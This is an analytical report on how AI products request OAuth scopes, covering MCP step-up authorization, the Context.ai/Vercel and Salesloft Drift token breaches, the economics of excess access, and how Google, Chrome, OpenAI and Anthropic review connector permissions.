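The interviews show that these mistakes happen but not how often, since Tahaei and colleagues spoke to only 19 people and relied on their memories. All 19 built phone apps, but copying and confusion should also affect AI integrations, because sample code for OAuth usually includes a list of scopes that a developer can paste along with the rest. Libraries may have a smaller effect. On Android, a library can add permissions to an app without the developer noticing, whereas an OAuth request lists its scopes in one place, where the developer can read them.

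### How MCP clients choose scopes

A developer who connects an AI product to a service through MCP may not choose the scopes at all. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules of July 2026 set out how the product should select them:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and may name the scopes the client needs.
2. If the server names any scopes, the client requests those.
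3. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, called scopes_supported. If there is no list, the client leaves the choice to the service that issues the token.
4. When the client later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses again and names the scopes for that operation.
5. The client adds these to the scopes it requested before, seeks authorization for the combined set, and tries again.

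The last two steps are step-up authorization. Suppose a file-storage server has four scopes: files:read, files:write, files:delete and admin. A user asks an AI product to summarise a document and then correct a mistake in it.

| What the server does | Scopes after connecting | Scopes after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Names files:read | files:read | files:read, files:write |
| Names nothing, but lists only files:read | files:read | files:read, files:write |
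| Names nothing, and lists all four scopes | All four | All four |

The client follows the rules in every row. The request is broad only in the last row, because of how the server's developer filled in the list.

The client falls back on requesting every listed scope because it can't know what an unfamiliar server's scopes are for. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, this lets the user and the service that issues the token decide what to allow. But the user has control only if the consent screen lets them refuse individual scopes and they can work out what each one does.

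Under the rules, scopes_supported is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires. Its name suggests a complete list, though, and the guide lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It also warns against bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts.

Step-up requests can also be broad. In the example, the server could respond to the attempted correction by naming only files:write. But to reduce the number of prompts, the guide recommends adding related scopes that people often use together, which might include files:delete. It also allows a server to include scopes it expects the client to need soon. A server can therefore follow the guide and still ask someone who only tried to correct a document for permission to delete files.

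Each new request includes the scopes requested earlier, so the list grows over time. A user who asks the product to delete one old file leaves it with permission to delete others, and the step-up procedure has no step for giving a scope back. The procedure can also bring back scopes the user has refused, because the client combines the new scopes with those it previously *requested*. Someone who unticked files:delete at the start could be asked for it again at the next step-up. Another passage of the rules refers to previously *granted* scopes, which would exclude files:delete, so two clients could reasonably behave differently.

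The rule about keeping earlier scopes prevents clients from losing permissions they still need. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a test at WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting AI agents to business data. The client connected with permission to read employee records. When it tried to change one, the server named the writing scope, and the client requested that scope alone and lost permission to read. The next time it needed to read a record, it requested the reading scope alone and lost permission to write. The browser opened new consent screens in an endless loop.

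Under earlier MCP rules, the server was supposed to repeat the scopes a client already had. If the server left them out, the standard software for building clients did not keep them, so a client could get stuck in a loop of losing scopes and requesting them again. A developer could have escaped this loop by requesting every scope at the start.

Many clients could not request additional permissions through step-up authorization. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a post on Cursor's forum, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported that the editor displayed the insufficient-scope error but users could approve the missing scope only by logging out and starting again. A respondent had trouble finding a server to test this on because every one they used granted the same permissions as the user's own account. In April 2026, WunderGraph warned in its documentation that most MCP clients,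 including Claude Code, did not yet support step-up authorization.

Both reports predate the July rules, and clients may have improved since. Until most clients support step-up, a server that starts with narrow scopes risks offering tools that fail when people use them. Its developer can avoid this by naming every scope in the first response, and the client will then request them all.

MCP's scopes also cover only the connection between the AI product and the server. If the server has its own access to another service, the MCP procedure does not determine the scopes for that second connection. An AI product could therefore have only a read-only scope on a file server that has permission to edit and delete everything in the user's Drive.

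## Who bears the cost of excess access

When an attacker steals an AI product's access tokens, much of the damage falls on people other than the developer, some of whom may never have heard of the product. A developer who doesn't pay for that damage has little reason to consider it when choosing which scopes to request.

Connecting a mailbox creates what economists call an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The user's colleagues, clients and relatives wrote many of the messages but never saw the consent screen, so they bear a cost even if nobody steals anything.

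A related problem is information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other about what they are exchanging. A user can read the scopes on a consent screen, but can't see how well the developer guards the tokens or whether the product uses all the access it requests.

Both problems were present in a breach that two companies, Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed in April 2026.

### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

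Context.ai sells AI software to companies. In June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, which people could sign up for on their own without negotiating a contract. The suite's agents built documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and users could let them act in other apps. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

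Vercel (2026) published its own account of the breach. Together, the two companies describe these events:

1. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment. It did not yet know that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to Office Suite users.
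2. The intruder took over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, apparently with one of those tokens.
3. From there, the intruder got into the employee's Vercel account and then into Vercel's internal systems.
4. The intruder listed and decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys for other services.
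5. On 19 April, Context.ai published its statement and Vercel named the source of the attack. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

Context.ai and Vercel each place some of the responsibility on the other, and both can be right. Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant broad access to a company account. Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai.

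Neither company listed the scopes that the employee granted, so it's unclear whether the Office Suite had more access than it needed. An agent that edits a user's documents needs fairly broad access to files. It's also unclear whether narrower scopes would have stopped the attack. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that Vercel had not explained how the intruder got from the Workspace account into its systems. One possibility is that the intruder found passwords in the employee's email or files. If the password was in an email, a token that covered only documents would have stopped the attack there.

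Closing the Office Suite did not by itself cancel its users' authorizations at Google. Context.ai doesn't mention revoking them in March. On 19 April, Vercel urged Workspace administrators to check immediately whether anyone in their organisation still used the app.

### Claims the companies have not confirmed

Security firms, customers and a self-described hacker have added details that neither company's account supports:

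- **Malware.** Hudson Rock, a security firm, linked the breach to password-stealing malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro lists this as confirmed and cites Context.ai among its sources, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention malware. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link unconfirmed.
- **An early leak.** One Vercel customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. If he is right, somebody had exposed at least one credential nine days before Vercel told its customers.
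- **Stolen company data.** Someone claiming to belong to ShinyHunters, a hacking group, offered Vercel's data for sale, including records on about 580 employees. Known members of the group denied involvement.
- **Help from AI.** Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack. He was judging by the attackers' speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems.

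Trend Micro first reported that the intruder had access for 22 months. It later corrected this to about two months and withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers across the whole platform.

### Who lost what

The table covers only what the two companies have acknowledged.

| Who | Part in granting the access | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Designed the product and held the tokens | Hired investigators and closed the product |
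| Office Suite users | Granted access to their accounts | Some probably had their tokens stolen |
| Vercel | Apparently allowed employees to make such grants | An intruder in its systems, and an incident that stayed open for six months |
| Some Vercel customers | None | Exposed credentials, which they had to replace |

Neither company has put a price on these losses. Context.ai's loss may have been small, because it describes the Office Suite as a legacy system and now serves companies from a separate platform.

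Vercel's customers are the clearest victims of an externality, because they had no dealings with Context.ai and no say in what the employee clicked. Vercel describes those affected as a limited subset of its customers, plus a small number of accounts that it identified later. Even customers whose keys nobody misused had to check their environment variables. Trend Micro estimates that a typical Vercel project has 10 to 30, so a company with five affected projects might have had to check 50 to 150. Deleting the Vercel account would not have helped, because a stolen database password would still have worked.

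Context.ai and Vercel both contributed to the exposure. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading it back, and the company says the intruder decrypted only variables without that mark. According to Trend Micro, new variables were non-sensitive unless the customer changed the setting. Like a broad scope, this default saved people a step during setup but exposed more in a breach.

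The breach also shows a limit to what better disclosure could do, because a consent screen can't warn users about something the developer hasn't noticed. The employee could not have known how well Context.ai guarded its tokens, and for some weeks Context.ai itself didn't realise that the intruder had probably taken them. It learned this partly from information that Vercel provided.

### Adding outside losses to the developer's sums

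In the earlier email example, the broad request was worth 11.4 per sign-up to the developer and the narrow one 10.4. These figures do not count any harm to other people.

Suppose the broad request causes an average extra outside loss of 2 per activated user. Most users will never suffer a breach, but each could carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a theft that costs other people 2,000.

| For every 100 sign-ups | Narrow request first | Broad request first |
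|---|---|---|
| Users who activate | 80 | 76 |
| Value to the developer | 1,040 | 1,140 |
| Extra outside loss | 0 | 152 |
| Value after the outside loss | 1,040 | 988 |
| Value per sign-up after the outside loss | 10.4 | 9.88 |

Once the sums include everyone, the narrow request is better. The developer doesn't pay the outside loss, so it still chooses the broad one.

The broad request can be better overall even when it causes losses the developer doesn't bear. The developer gains 100 from it across 76 users, so the narrow request is better overall only if the extra loss exceeds about 1.32 per user. At a loss of 2 per user, the developer would switch to the narrow request if it had to pay for more than about 66% of the damage.

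Better information could also change the result, because if users understood the risk, enough of them might refuse the broad request to make the narrow one more profitable. But users would mainly weigh the risk to themselves. Even a well-informed Vercel employee might not have thought about the passwords of Vercel's customers. Informing users can therefore correct the asymmetry but leave much of the externality in place.

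### The Salesloft Drift breach

A similar breach in August 2025 affected far more organisations. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to find and talk to potential buyers. It can connect to Salesforce, which many companies use to keep customer records.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop. From at least 8 to 18 August, the attacker used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from those customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025).

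A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the breach had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably in between, since some companies that lost data may not have announced it.

The Drift breach shows why an attack on one developer can cause such large losses for others. A developer stores the tokens for all its customers together, so a thief who reaches the store can use them all within days. Each token's scopes determine how much it exposes. The breach is not evidence that Drift asked for too much access, because these sources don't compare its permissions with its features.

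### Whether users avoid apps that ask for more

Requesting broad access would hurt developers too if it led users to avoid their products. Kummer and Schulte (2016), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, looked for this effect in data on about 300,000 Android apps, collected in 2012 and 2014. At the time, users saw an app's full list of permissions before installing it.

The researchers focused on 12 privacy-sensitive permissions, such as reading text messages or finding the phone's location. Half of the free apps requested at least one of these, compared with 22% of paid apps. Free and paid apps may have different functions, so the researchers also compared 496 pairs in which one developer offered free and paid versions with the same functions. In 191 pairs, or 39%, the free version requested more of these permissions. The paid version requested more in only one pair.

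The paid versions worked without the extra permissions, so the apps' features can't have needed them. Kummer and Schulte suspect that developers used the permissions to make money, for example through advertising or data sales. This motive differs from avoiding a second consent screen, and it may be weaker for an AI product that charges a subscription.

Whether users minded is harder to establish. The researchers tried several comparisons, controlling for characteristics such as price, ratings and category:

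| Comparison | Difference for apps with sensitive permissions |
|---|---|
| All apps, any sensitive permission | No clear difference in installations |
| All apps, a sensitive permission unusual for the app's category | About 22% fewer installations |
| Apps that changed their permissions during the study | Growth about 2 percentage points lower per month |
| The 496 matched pairs | About 10% fewer installations, which could be due to chance |

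Kummer and Schulte describe the largest effect as 25%, but they measured installations on a logarithmic scale, and the result converts to about 22%.

The third row is the most persuasive because it compares each app with itself at different times. Installations of these apps grew by about 15% a month on average, so losing two percentage points is noticeable but not severe. Apps with unusual permissions were also about eight percentage points less likely to survive for two years. Some may simply have been worse apps, which would make the effect of the permissions look larger than it was.

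If penalties like these applied to AI integrations, they might or might not change the developer's decision. The break-even point in the email example was a 13% drop, so a 22% drop would change the decision, but a 10% drop would not.

Even a large drop in installations of apps that request excess access would reflect what users want for themselves, and it might not match the harm to others. Kummer and Schulte note that employees who grant too many rights on a work device can compromise their employer's security, and that one person's choice of app can affect friends' privacy.

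### Popular apps request more

In *Is this App Safe?* (2012), Chia, Yamamoto and Asokan examined three platforms in 2011, mainly using samples of 1,860 Android apps, 5,943 Chrome extensions and 27,029 Facebook apps. On all three platforms, popular apps requested more permissions than less popular ones. The researchers concluded that developers had "no disincentives" for requesting too much.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, since popular apps often have more features. Kummer and Schulte found the same pattern when they compared permissions with installations, but it disappeared once they controlled for price, ratings and other characteristics. Chia and colleagues did not analyse the apps' code, so they couldn't tell which permissions were unnecessary.

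They found that better-rated apps requested no fewer permissions than others, and if anything slightly more. Picking the highest-rated app therefore doesn't protect a user from broad requests. People rate what they notice, such as whether the app crashes or does its job, and few can see what the developer does with their contacts.

The researchers also worried that the pattern could sustain itself. If all the popular apps ask for long lists of permissions, users come to see them as normal, and developers have less reason to shorten the lists.

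### Competition between developers

Users can punish a broad request only if they have somewhere else to go. Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020), in *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, studied this with about 1.5 million Android apps, recorded every three months from October 2015 to January 2018. They used Google's lists of similar apps to work out which apps competed with each other. This produced more than 30,000 small markets, almost a third of them highly concentrated, according to ZEW's *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*. (ZEW is a German economic research institute that took part in the study.)

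The average app requested 1.33 of the 25 permissions that the researchers considered sensitive. Free apps requested more of these permissions if they had a large market share or if a few apps dominated their market, but this link did not hold for paid apps. The conference paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

A dominant app might collect more data because it faces little competition, or it might have become dominant by collecting data. To separate these explanations, Kesler and colleagues used Google's creation of eight new app store categories, announced in July 2016. Apps that moved into them became easier to compare with their rivals. Concentration in the affected markets fell, and the apps requested fewer sensitive permissions afterwards.

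Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, measured the effect in China. In January 2017, the Chinese government restricted VPNs, which many people used to reach banned foreign apps. Permitted apps in categories such as chat and news then faced less competition, while banking and weather apps had no banned rivals and were largely unaffected. Wang used the permissions declared in about 327,000 versions of Android apps to compare the two groups before and after the restriction, weighting the unaffected apps so that their trend before the restriction matched that of the affected ones.

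| Categories | Rise in permissions | Rise in sensitive permissions |
|---|---|---|
| All those with banned rivals | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Those where at least two banned apps had been popular | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Those where no banned app had been popular | 1.8%, possibly chance | 2.3%, possibly chance |

The effect was largest where competition fell most, which makes other explanations less likely. Wang also found no substantial growth in the apps' functions that would explain the extra permissions. But the effect was small. Apps in the affected categories had averaged about 30 permissions beforehand, so a 3% rise is roughly one more per app. Competition appears to reduce extra requests slightly, but apps in competitive categories still requested many permissions.

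One reason may be that users didn't see most of the requests. Android asked users to approve only 41 of the 754 permissions that appeared more than 50 times in Wang's data. Users who see Google's consent screen are better placed to compare products, if they understand how Gmail scopes differ.

### Pressure from corporate buyers

Companies that buy software have more power than individual users. A large customer can review a vendor's security, refuse to sign until the vendor asks for less access, and make the vendor liable for a breach. Vendors also have a reputation to protect. On this view, vendors that sell to companies will limit the access they request even without outside rules.

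In the email example, a contract would change the developer's choice if it made the developer pay for more than two thirds of the outside loss. However, a contract protects only the people who sign it, and a small company can't pay for more damage than it can afford. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. One of its employees had signed up for a self-serve product, so there was no purchase at which Vercel could have reviewed the scopes or negotiated liability. Trend Micro argues that this is typical, and that most organizations let employees authorize tools with little central review.

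Users may reasonably trust an established company to look after their data, but that trust also lets the company ask for more access. A new competitor has to ask for less to win the same users. In Kummer and Schulte's data, among apps connected to well-known websites and companies, those with sensitive permissions had more installations. Similarly, Chia and colleagues found that Android apps and Chrome extensions whose developers had a website requested more permissions than those whose developers had none.

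The victims of the Drift breach included Google, Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March* (2025). All four sell security products and presumably examine their suppliers more closely than most buyers do. Their reviews may have limited what Drift could reach, but didn't prevent the loss.

Context.ai offers the most direct comparison between a product for companies and a self-serve one. Its enterprise product runs inside the customer's own systems, which can be disconnected from the internet. For the self-serve Office Suite, an intruder in Context.ai's AWS environment could reach the tokens. This difference would make sense if corporate buyers insist on more control. But it concerns where the software runs, and Context.ai doesn't say whether the enterprise product requests fewer permissions. An AI product with broad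 access to a company's files can still do a lot of damage when it runs inside that company's network.

Kummer and Schulte's matched pairs suggest that developers ask for less access when customers pay, but those customers were individuals buying phone apps. Claude Tag, a workplace product whose Gmail connection offers no choice of scopes, is evidence against this pattern. A fair test would compare the scopes that self-serve and corporate versions of the same AI product request for the same features.

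## How platforms review requested scopes

A developer may ignore harm to other people, but the platform that holds the accounts can refuse the request for access. Of the platforms compared here, Google has the most detailed review process. Its reviewers ask developers to justify each sensitive or restricted scope, but they rely heavily on the developer's description of the product.

### A mail assistant in Google's review

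Suppose a three-person company has built Pigeonhole, an AI assistant that summarises a Gmail inbox, adds dates from emails to Google Calendar and saves attachments to Google Drive. The company plans to add a sorting feature next year. To avoid asking again later, it requests gmail.modify, calendar.events and full access to Drive.

Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes what the company has to do:

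1. It declares every scope in Google's developer console, which groups them by class.
2. It publishes a home page and a privacy policy, and proves that it owns the web domain.
3. It picks its type of product from a list of permitted types.
4. It explains in writing how it will use the restricted scopes and why narrower ones would not be enough.
5. It records a video that shows the consent screen and the feature behind each sensitive or restricted scope.

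Google's reviewers then reply by email. Checking the company's name and branding takes two to three business days, according to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Google allows ten business days for sensitive scopes and six weeks for restricted ones, but doesn't guarantee these times. If Pigeonhole launches without approval, its users see a warning, and Google disables sign-in after 100 new users. The company can't reset that count.

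Pigeonhole easily qualifies for Gmail access. Google allows access for email programs, automatic backup, productivity tools and reporting services, and gives "generative AI summaries" as an example of a productivity tool. It refuses access to mobile keyboards and tools that export mail only once. The list excludes products with little reason to access a mailbox, but an assistant that sends and deletes mail qualifies as a productivity tool just as easily as one that only reads it.

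The scopes themselves are a harder test, and Google's rules would probably narrow two of the three:

| Scope requested | What Pigeonhole uses it for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.modify | Summaries, and sorting that nobody has built yet | gmail.readonly, because Google rejects requests for future features |
| calendar.events | Adding dates to the calendar | Approval, if the explanation is specific |
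| Full Drive access | Saving attachments as new files | drive.file, which covers files the product creates |

When reviewers recommend a narrower scope, the developer either confirms the change or explains why it would not work. Before making an exception, Google wants evidence that the narrower scope would limit the product.

Google's published advice is less helpful for Gmail than for Drive. It suggests gmail.send and gmail.labels as narrower substitutes for gmail.modify, but neither scope lets an app read messages. It suggests gmail.readonly only to developers who have asked for full access. It also gives contradictory advice for products that send mail without managing drafts, recommending gmail.send in one place and gmail.compose in another. A reviewer may well give better advice by email, but a developer choosing scopes from the table could end up with too much access.

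The video helps reviewers spot a scope that no feature uses, but it less reliably exposes a broad scope with a trivial use. For example, Pigeonhole's developers could demonstrate a need for gmail.modify by adding a button that archives one message, even if hardly anyone would press it.

Google also has rules for AI products that apply once they have access. Developers must guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads and the model follows them. They also may not use the data to train a general AI model. Neither rule reduces the access a stolen token would give.

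### The security assessment

Because Pigeonhole sends emails to its own server for summarising, it must also pass a Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) every year to use gmail.readonly. This requirement applies to any product that can access restricted data from or through a server. An assistant that ran its AI model entirely on the user's computer would apparently avoid the assessment, but its scopes would still be reviewed.

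An independent laboratory carries out the assessment at one of two levels. At Assurance Level 1 (AL1), the laboratory checks evidence supplied by the developer, while at Assurance Level 2 (AL2) it tests the product. Google chooses the level based on the number of users, the scopes and other signs of risk, according to its *Security Assessment*, and a product that has passed at AL2 stays at that level in later years.

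Google charges nothing, but the laboratories do. The prices below come from two of them, as listed in TAC Security's *Google CASA Partner* and Leviathan Security Group's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)*.

| Assessor and plan | Level | Price | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC Security, basic | AL1 | $675 | Finishes in 2–3 weeks |
| TAC Security, unlimited assessments | AL1 | $4,500 | Finishes in 1–2 weeks |
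| TAC Security, enterprise | AL2 | $5,400 | Finishes in 2–4 weeks |
| Leviathan, cheapest | AL1 | $3,000 | Starts within 30 days |
| Leviathan, fastest | AL1 | $6,000 | Starts within 2 days |

The assessment covers whether a company can keep data secure and delete it when a user asks. Google's reviewers judge separately whether the company needs the data. The assessment may reduce the chance that someone steals Pigeonhole's tokens, while narrower scopes reduce what a thief could do with them.

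Developers report very different waiting times. Nango, which helps its customers prepare for the review, says Google often approves restricted scopes in under a week, though the assessment takes longer. But one contributor to *OAuth Verification stuck on Privacy Policy phase for over 6 weeks* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, had waited nearly three months for a decision on a privacy policy. Google had not yet begun to check whether that product's scopes were the minimum it needed. Neither account gives a typical time, because Nango has a reason to publicise fast reviews and people rarely post about reviews that went smoothly.

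### What the review rewards

The cost of the assessment should encourage developers to stay below the restricted class if they can. Google promotes drive.file and gmail.send as scopes that don't require one. Developers give each other similar advice. When Temple (2026), in *CASA Assessment*, asked about paying at least $675 per app, another developer replied that a sensitive scope could often replace the restricted one. In a separate discussion started by loknload (2026), a contributor suggested either using a sensitive scope or staying under 100 users.

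These exchanges show that developers know about the incentive, but not how many change their requests because of it. Some developers also can't act on it, because their products need a restricted scope. A Drive tool that saves its own files can use drive.file instead. A mail summariser can avoid a restricted scope only if it can work as a Gmail add-on, which reads messages while it is running. An assistant that prepares a digest overnight will need one.

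Once a developer has accepted the assessment, the fee should do little to discourage further restricted scopes. Pigeonhole would pay TAC Security $675 for an AL1 assessment with gmail.readonly, and probably the same with gmail.modify. The fee can vary, because Google considers the sensitivity of the data when it sets the assessment level. Nango has heard that requesting ten or more restricted scopes can trigger the most demanding assessment. TAC Security charges eight times as much for AL2 as for its basic AL1 plan. A developer therefore has a reason to avoid a long list of restricted scopes, but little reason to choose the narrower of two.

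Offroad's audit of marketplace apps is consistent with this prediction. It found 266 apps whose high-level access to Drive went beyond their stated purpose, so the review evidently lets some excess access through. The audit can't show whether the fee contributed to this, or how many more such apps there would have been without a review.

Reviewing each new scope probably also encourages developers to request everything at once. If Pigeonhole finishes its sorting feature in March, it has to submit gmail.modify for approval and may need another assessment. If it added three restricted scopes at different times during a year and each required a new assessment, it would pay for four assessments, including the original one. On TAC Security's basic plan, that would cost $2,700, instead of $675 for one assessment that covered everything. Each addition could also delay a finished feature by several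 weeks.

Google limits this incentive by refusing scopes for features that don't exist yet. A developer can still rush out a crude version of a feature to get its scope approved. Developers who can wait have the more honest option of adding the scope at the yearly renewal, when Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a full assessment even if the product hasn't changed.

Once Google approves a set of scopes, a developer doesn't have to request them all when a user first signs in. Pigeonhole could get gmail.modify approved as soon as sorting works, then follow Google's recommendation and request it only from people who try to sort their mail. The review therefore explains why a product might seek approval for many scopes at once, but it is a weaker explanation for a first consent screen that requests many scopes.

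The process also makes it awkward for developers to give up excess access. Google tells developers who want to replace a broad scope after approval to revoke users' existing tokens, ask those users to consent again, and submit the shorter list of scopes for verification. A developer who corrects an overly broad request therefore risks losing users.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects. Google could, because it changed the price in 2024. *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024) reproduces a message in which Google told developers they could no longer scan their own products for free. If the fee discourages developers from requesting restricted scopes, fewer new products should have requested them after May 2024 than before, and the drop should be largest among products that had a cheaper alternative.

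### Other stores and directories

Other platforms check different things before they let a product in:

| Platform | What it mainly checks | Rule on unnecessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store | The extension's code and behaviour | Developers must remove unused permissions |
| Microsoft publisher verification | Who the developer is | None |
| OpenAI's directory | The developer's identity and the plugin's tools | Developers may request only the permissions a plugin needs |
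| Anthropic's directory | The connector's tools and how it describes them | No specific rule on OAuth scopes |

Chrome's reviewers can inspect much of an extension's code, while Google's OAuth reviewers watch a video of a product that runs mostly on someone else's server. According to Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations*, if a reviewer finds an unused permission, the developer must either remove it, even if the extension lists it as optional, or appeal and explain how the extension uses it. This rule works well for forgotten permissions, but an extension that uses a broad permission for a narrow task would pass this particular check.

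Chrome extensions that ask to read many websites may also wait longer for approval, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Developers pay no fee, but the delay gives them a reason to name the sites they need. This incentive is weaker when every review is slow. In April 2026, Benz (2026) told developers in *PSA* that a surge of new extensions had lengthened waiting times. Google later reported that review times were back to normal.

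Since 1 August 2026, Chrome's rules have also allowed extension developers to collect only the data strictly necessary for the extension's stated purpose, which excludes data for analytics or future features (CyberInsider, 2026). This rule covers what an extension does with its permissions, so it could apply to the AI browser assistants that sent chats to analytics companies. It's too early to tell how strictly Google will enforce the rule.

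Microsoft's publisher verification checks the developer's identity. A developer links the product to a verified account in Microsoft's partner programme, and the consent screen shows a badge. The badge helps users spot an impostor, but a verified company can still request far more access than it needs.

OpenAI and Anthropic run directories of products that connect to their assistants, which OpenAI calls plugins and Anthropic calls connectors. Google reviews the company that will receive access to a user's account, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic review the product that their assistant will connect to. For example, OpenAI reviews the Dropbox plugin, but when a user connects Dropbox to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product receives the access. The directory rules can stop a plugin from collecting too much of the user's conversation and can make its actions clearer, but they put no outside check on how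 much of the user's Dropbox the AI company can reach.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* limit permission requests to what the plugin needs to work. They also forbid asking for information "just in case" and require developers to verify their identity. Anthropic's rules focus on tool design. They reject any tool that combines reading with writing, and require a label on each tool that changes or deletes data. Claude can then let a harmless search run but ask the user to approve a deletion.

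Separating the tools doesn't limit the access the token grants, because both tools may use the same credential. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may request more access than it strictly needs when a connector doesn't specify scopes.

By default, a third-party connector enters Anthropic's directory after only automated checks and is labeled "Community". Anthropic reviews some of the most useful ones in more depth and marks them "Verified". Users can also add a connector that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's *Connector verification* tells users to review the requested scopes themselves, whichever label a connector has.

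### Changes after approval

A connector may have narrow permissions when a platform or an employer approves it and broad ones a month later. PromptArmor, which sells software for monitoring AI suppliers, tracked 2,517 connectors and plugins for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, it reports that 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some way. Many of the changes were only new descriptions of tools, but others affected access:

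- Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes.
- Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live.
- Twenty-one connectors that could only read gained tools that create, edit or delete.

A few connectors probably account for most of the new scopes. Slack's went from 1 to 34, Brex's grew by 16 and Dropbox's went from 0 to 8. If PromptArmor counted these the same way it counted its total, those three account for 57 of the 86. The counts may also exaggerate how much access grew. The Dropbox connector already had eight tools, three of which could write, when PromptArmor recorded no scopes for it. Its developer may just have started listing permissions the connector already used.

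New tools can matter more than new scopes, because users have to approve a new scope but may never see a new tool. Suppose a file connector requests permission to read and delete files but offers only a search tool. If its developer later adds a deletion tool, that tool will work with the existing token. With a read-only token, it would fail until the user agreed to more access. A narrow scope therefore protects users from changes that no reviewer has looked at.

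According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI now regularly compares each plugin's tools with the versions it has published. New tools stay hidden, and changed tools keep their old descriptions, until they pass automated checks. But OpenAI stores only the descriptions, while the code stays on the developer's server. If a developer changes what a tool does without changing its description, comparing descriptions would not detect the change.

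Anthropic also promises ongoing reviews but warns users that developers can change their tools at any time. Some smaller edits get more attention, since Anthropic has a reviewer approve changes to a listing's tagline or icon before they appear.

### Vanished publishers

The developer can also disappear. Offroad found that 206 of the 2,890 apps in its audit, about 7%, had publishers whose web domains no longer worked. For 89 of the apps, anyone could buy the domain from an ordinary registrar.

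A buyer can send convincing email as the old publisher and may be able to take over the publisher's marketplace account by requesting a password reset. The buyer doesn't automatically receive the app's tokens, but if they also gained control of the app, they would inherit whatever access its users had granted.

Offroad's Philip Shteyn told Help Net Security that marketplace review is "mostly an approval-time check". Offroad gave its findings to Google and GitHub two weeks before publishing them. Both companies responded, but neither treated the findings as a security vulnerability that required immediate action. None of the apps Offroad reported had changed two weeks after disclosure.

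Two weeks is a short time to contact publishers and remove apps, especially if removal would break a tool that people still use. Shteyn's description also leaves out Google's yearly recertification. A publisher that has vanished can't complete a security assessment, so its restricted access should end within about a year if Google enforces the rule. Apps with only sensitive scopes don't have to renew such an assessment. Help Net Security doesn't report how many of the 206 apps held restricted scopes, or how many were on GitHub, so we can't tell from the finding whether the yearly check fails.

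Platforms could close much of this gap with a simple program that tests every publisher's domain each night and suspends new sign-ups for any publisher whose domain has expired. Stopping existing access is a harder decision, because a small developer may have forgotten to renew a domain.

### Restricting text messages and call logs

In October 2018, Google announced a stricter rule for Android. An app in the Google Play store could read text messages and call logs only if the user had chosen it as the default app for messages or calls, according to Inverse's *Google has cut app requests on Android for call and text*. A shopping app, for example, could no longer get access by explaining why the data would be useful.

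Ahn (2020), a product manager at Google Play, reported in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps with access to messages or call logs fell by 98%. Ahn wrote that the remaining 2% needed the data for their core function.

This is a very large fall. The rule removed access that apps already had, and it applied to the whole store. But the figure comes from Google, which didn't publish the number of apps or its method. Ahn credits developers with updating their apps but doesn't say how many apps left the store instead.

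Some of the apps in that 98% had a use for the data. Android Authority (2019) described the policy as divisive and noted that it had hobbled legitimate task automation and phone tracking apps. An automation app might, for example, have turned up the ringer when a particular person sent a message. Ending the app's access to messages removed a risk to its users, but it also took away a feature they had chosen.

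An equivalent rule for Gmail would let a product read mail only if the user had made it their main email program. That would remove much of the excess access, but it would also rule out nearly every AI mail assistant. The approach works best for powers that few products need. For instance, Google could reserve permanent deletion in Drive for backup and storage tools, though it would first have to create a scope that allows editing without deletion.

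### Small developers and the platforms' own products

Critics can argue that these reviews burden small companies and protect the platforms' own AI products. The $675 assessment fee is a heavier burden on small products, costing $3.38 per user for a product with 200 users and about 7 cents per user for one with 10,000. Temple expected to pass the cost on through a per-user charge. Established companies also have less work to do, because they may already hold security certificates that Google accepts in place of parts of the assessment.

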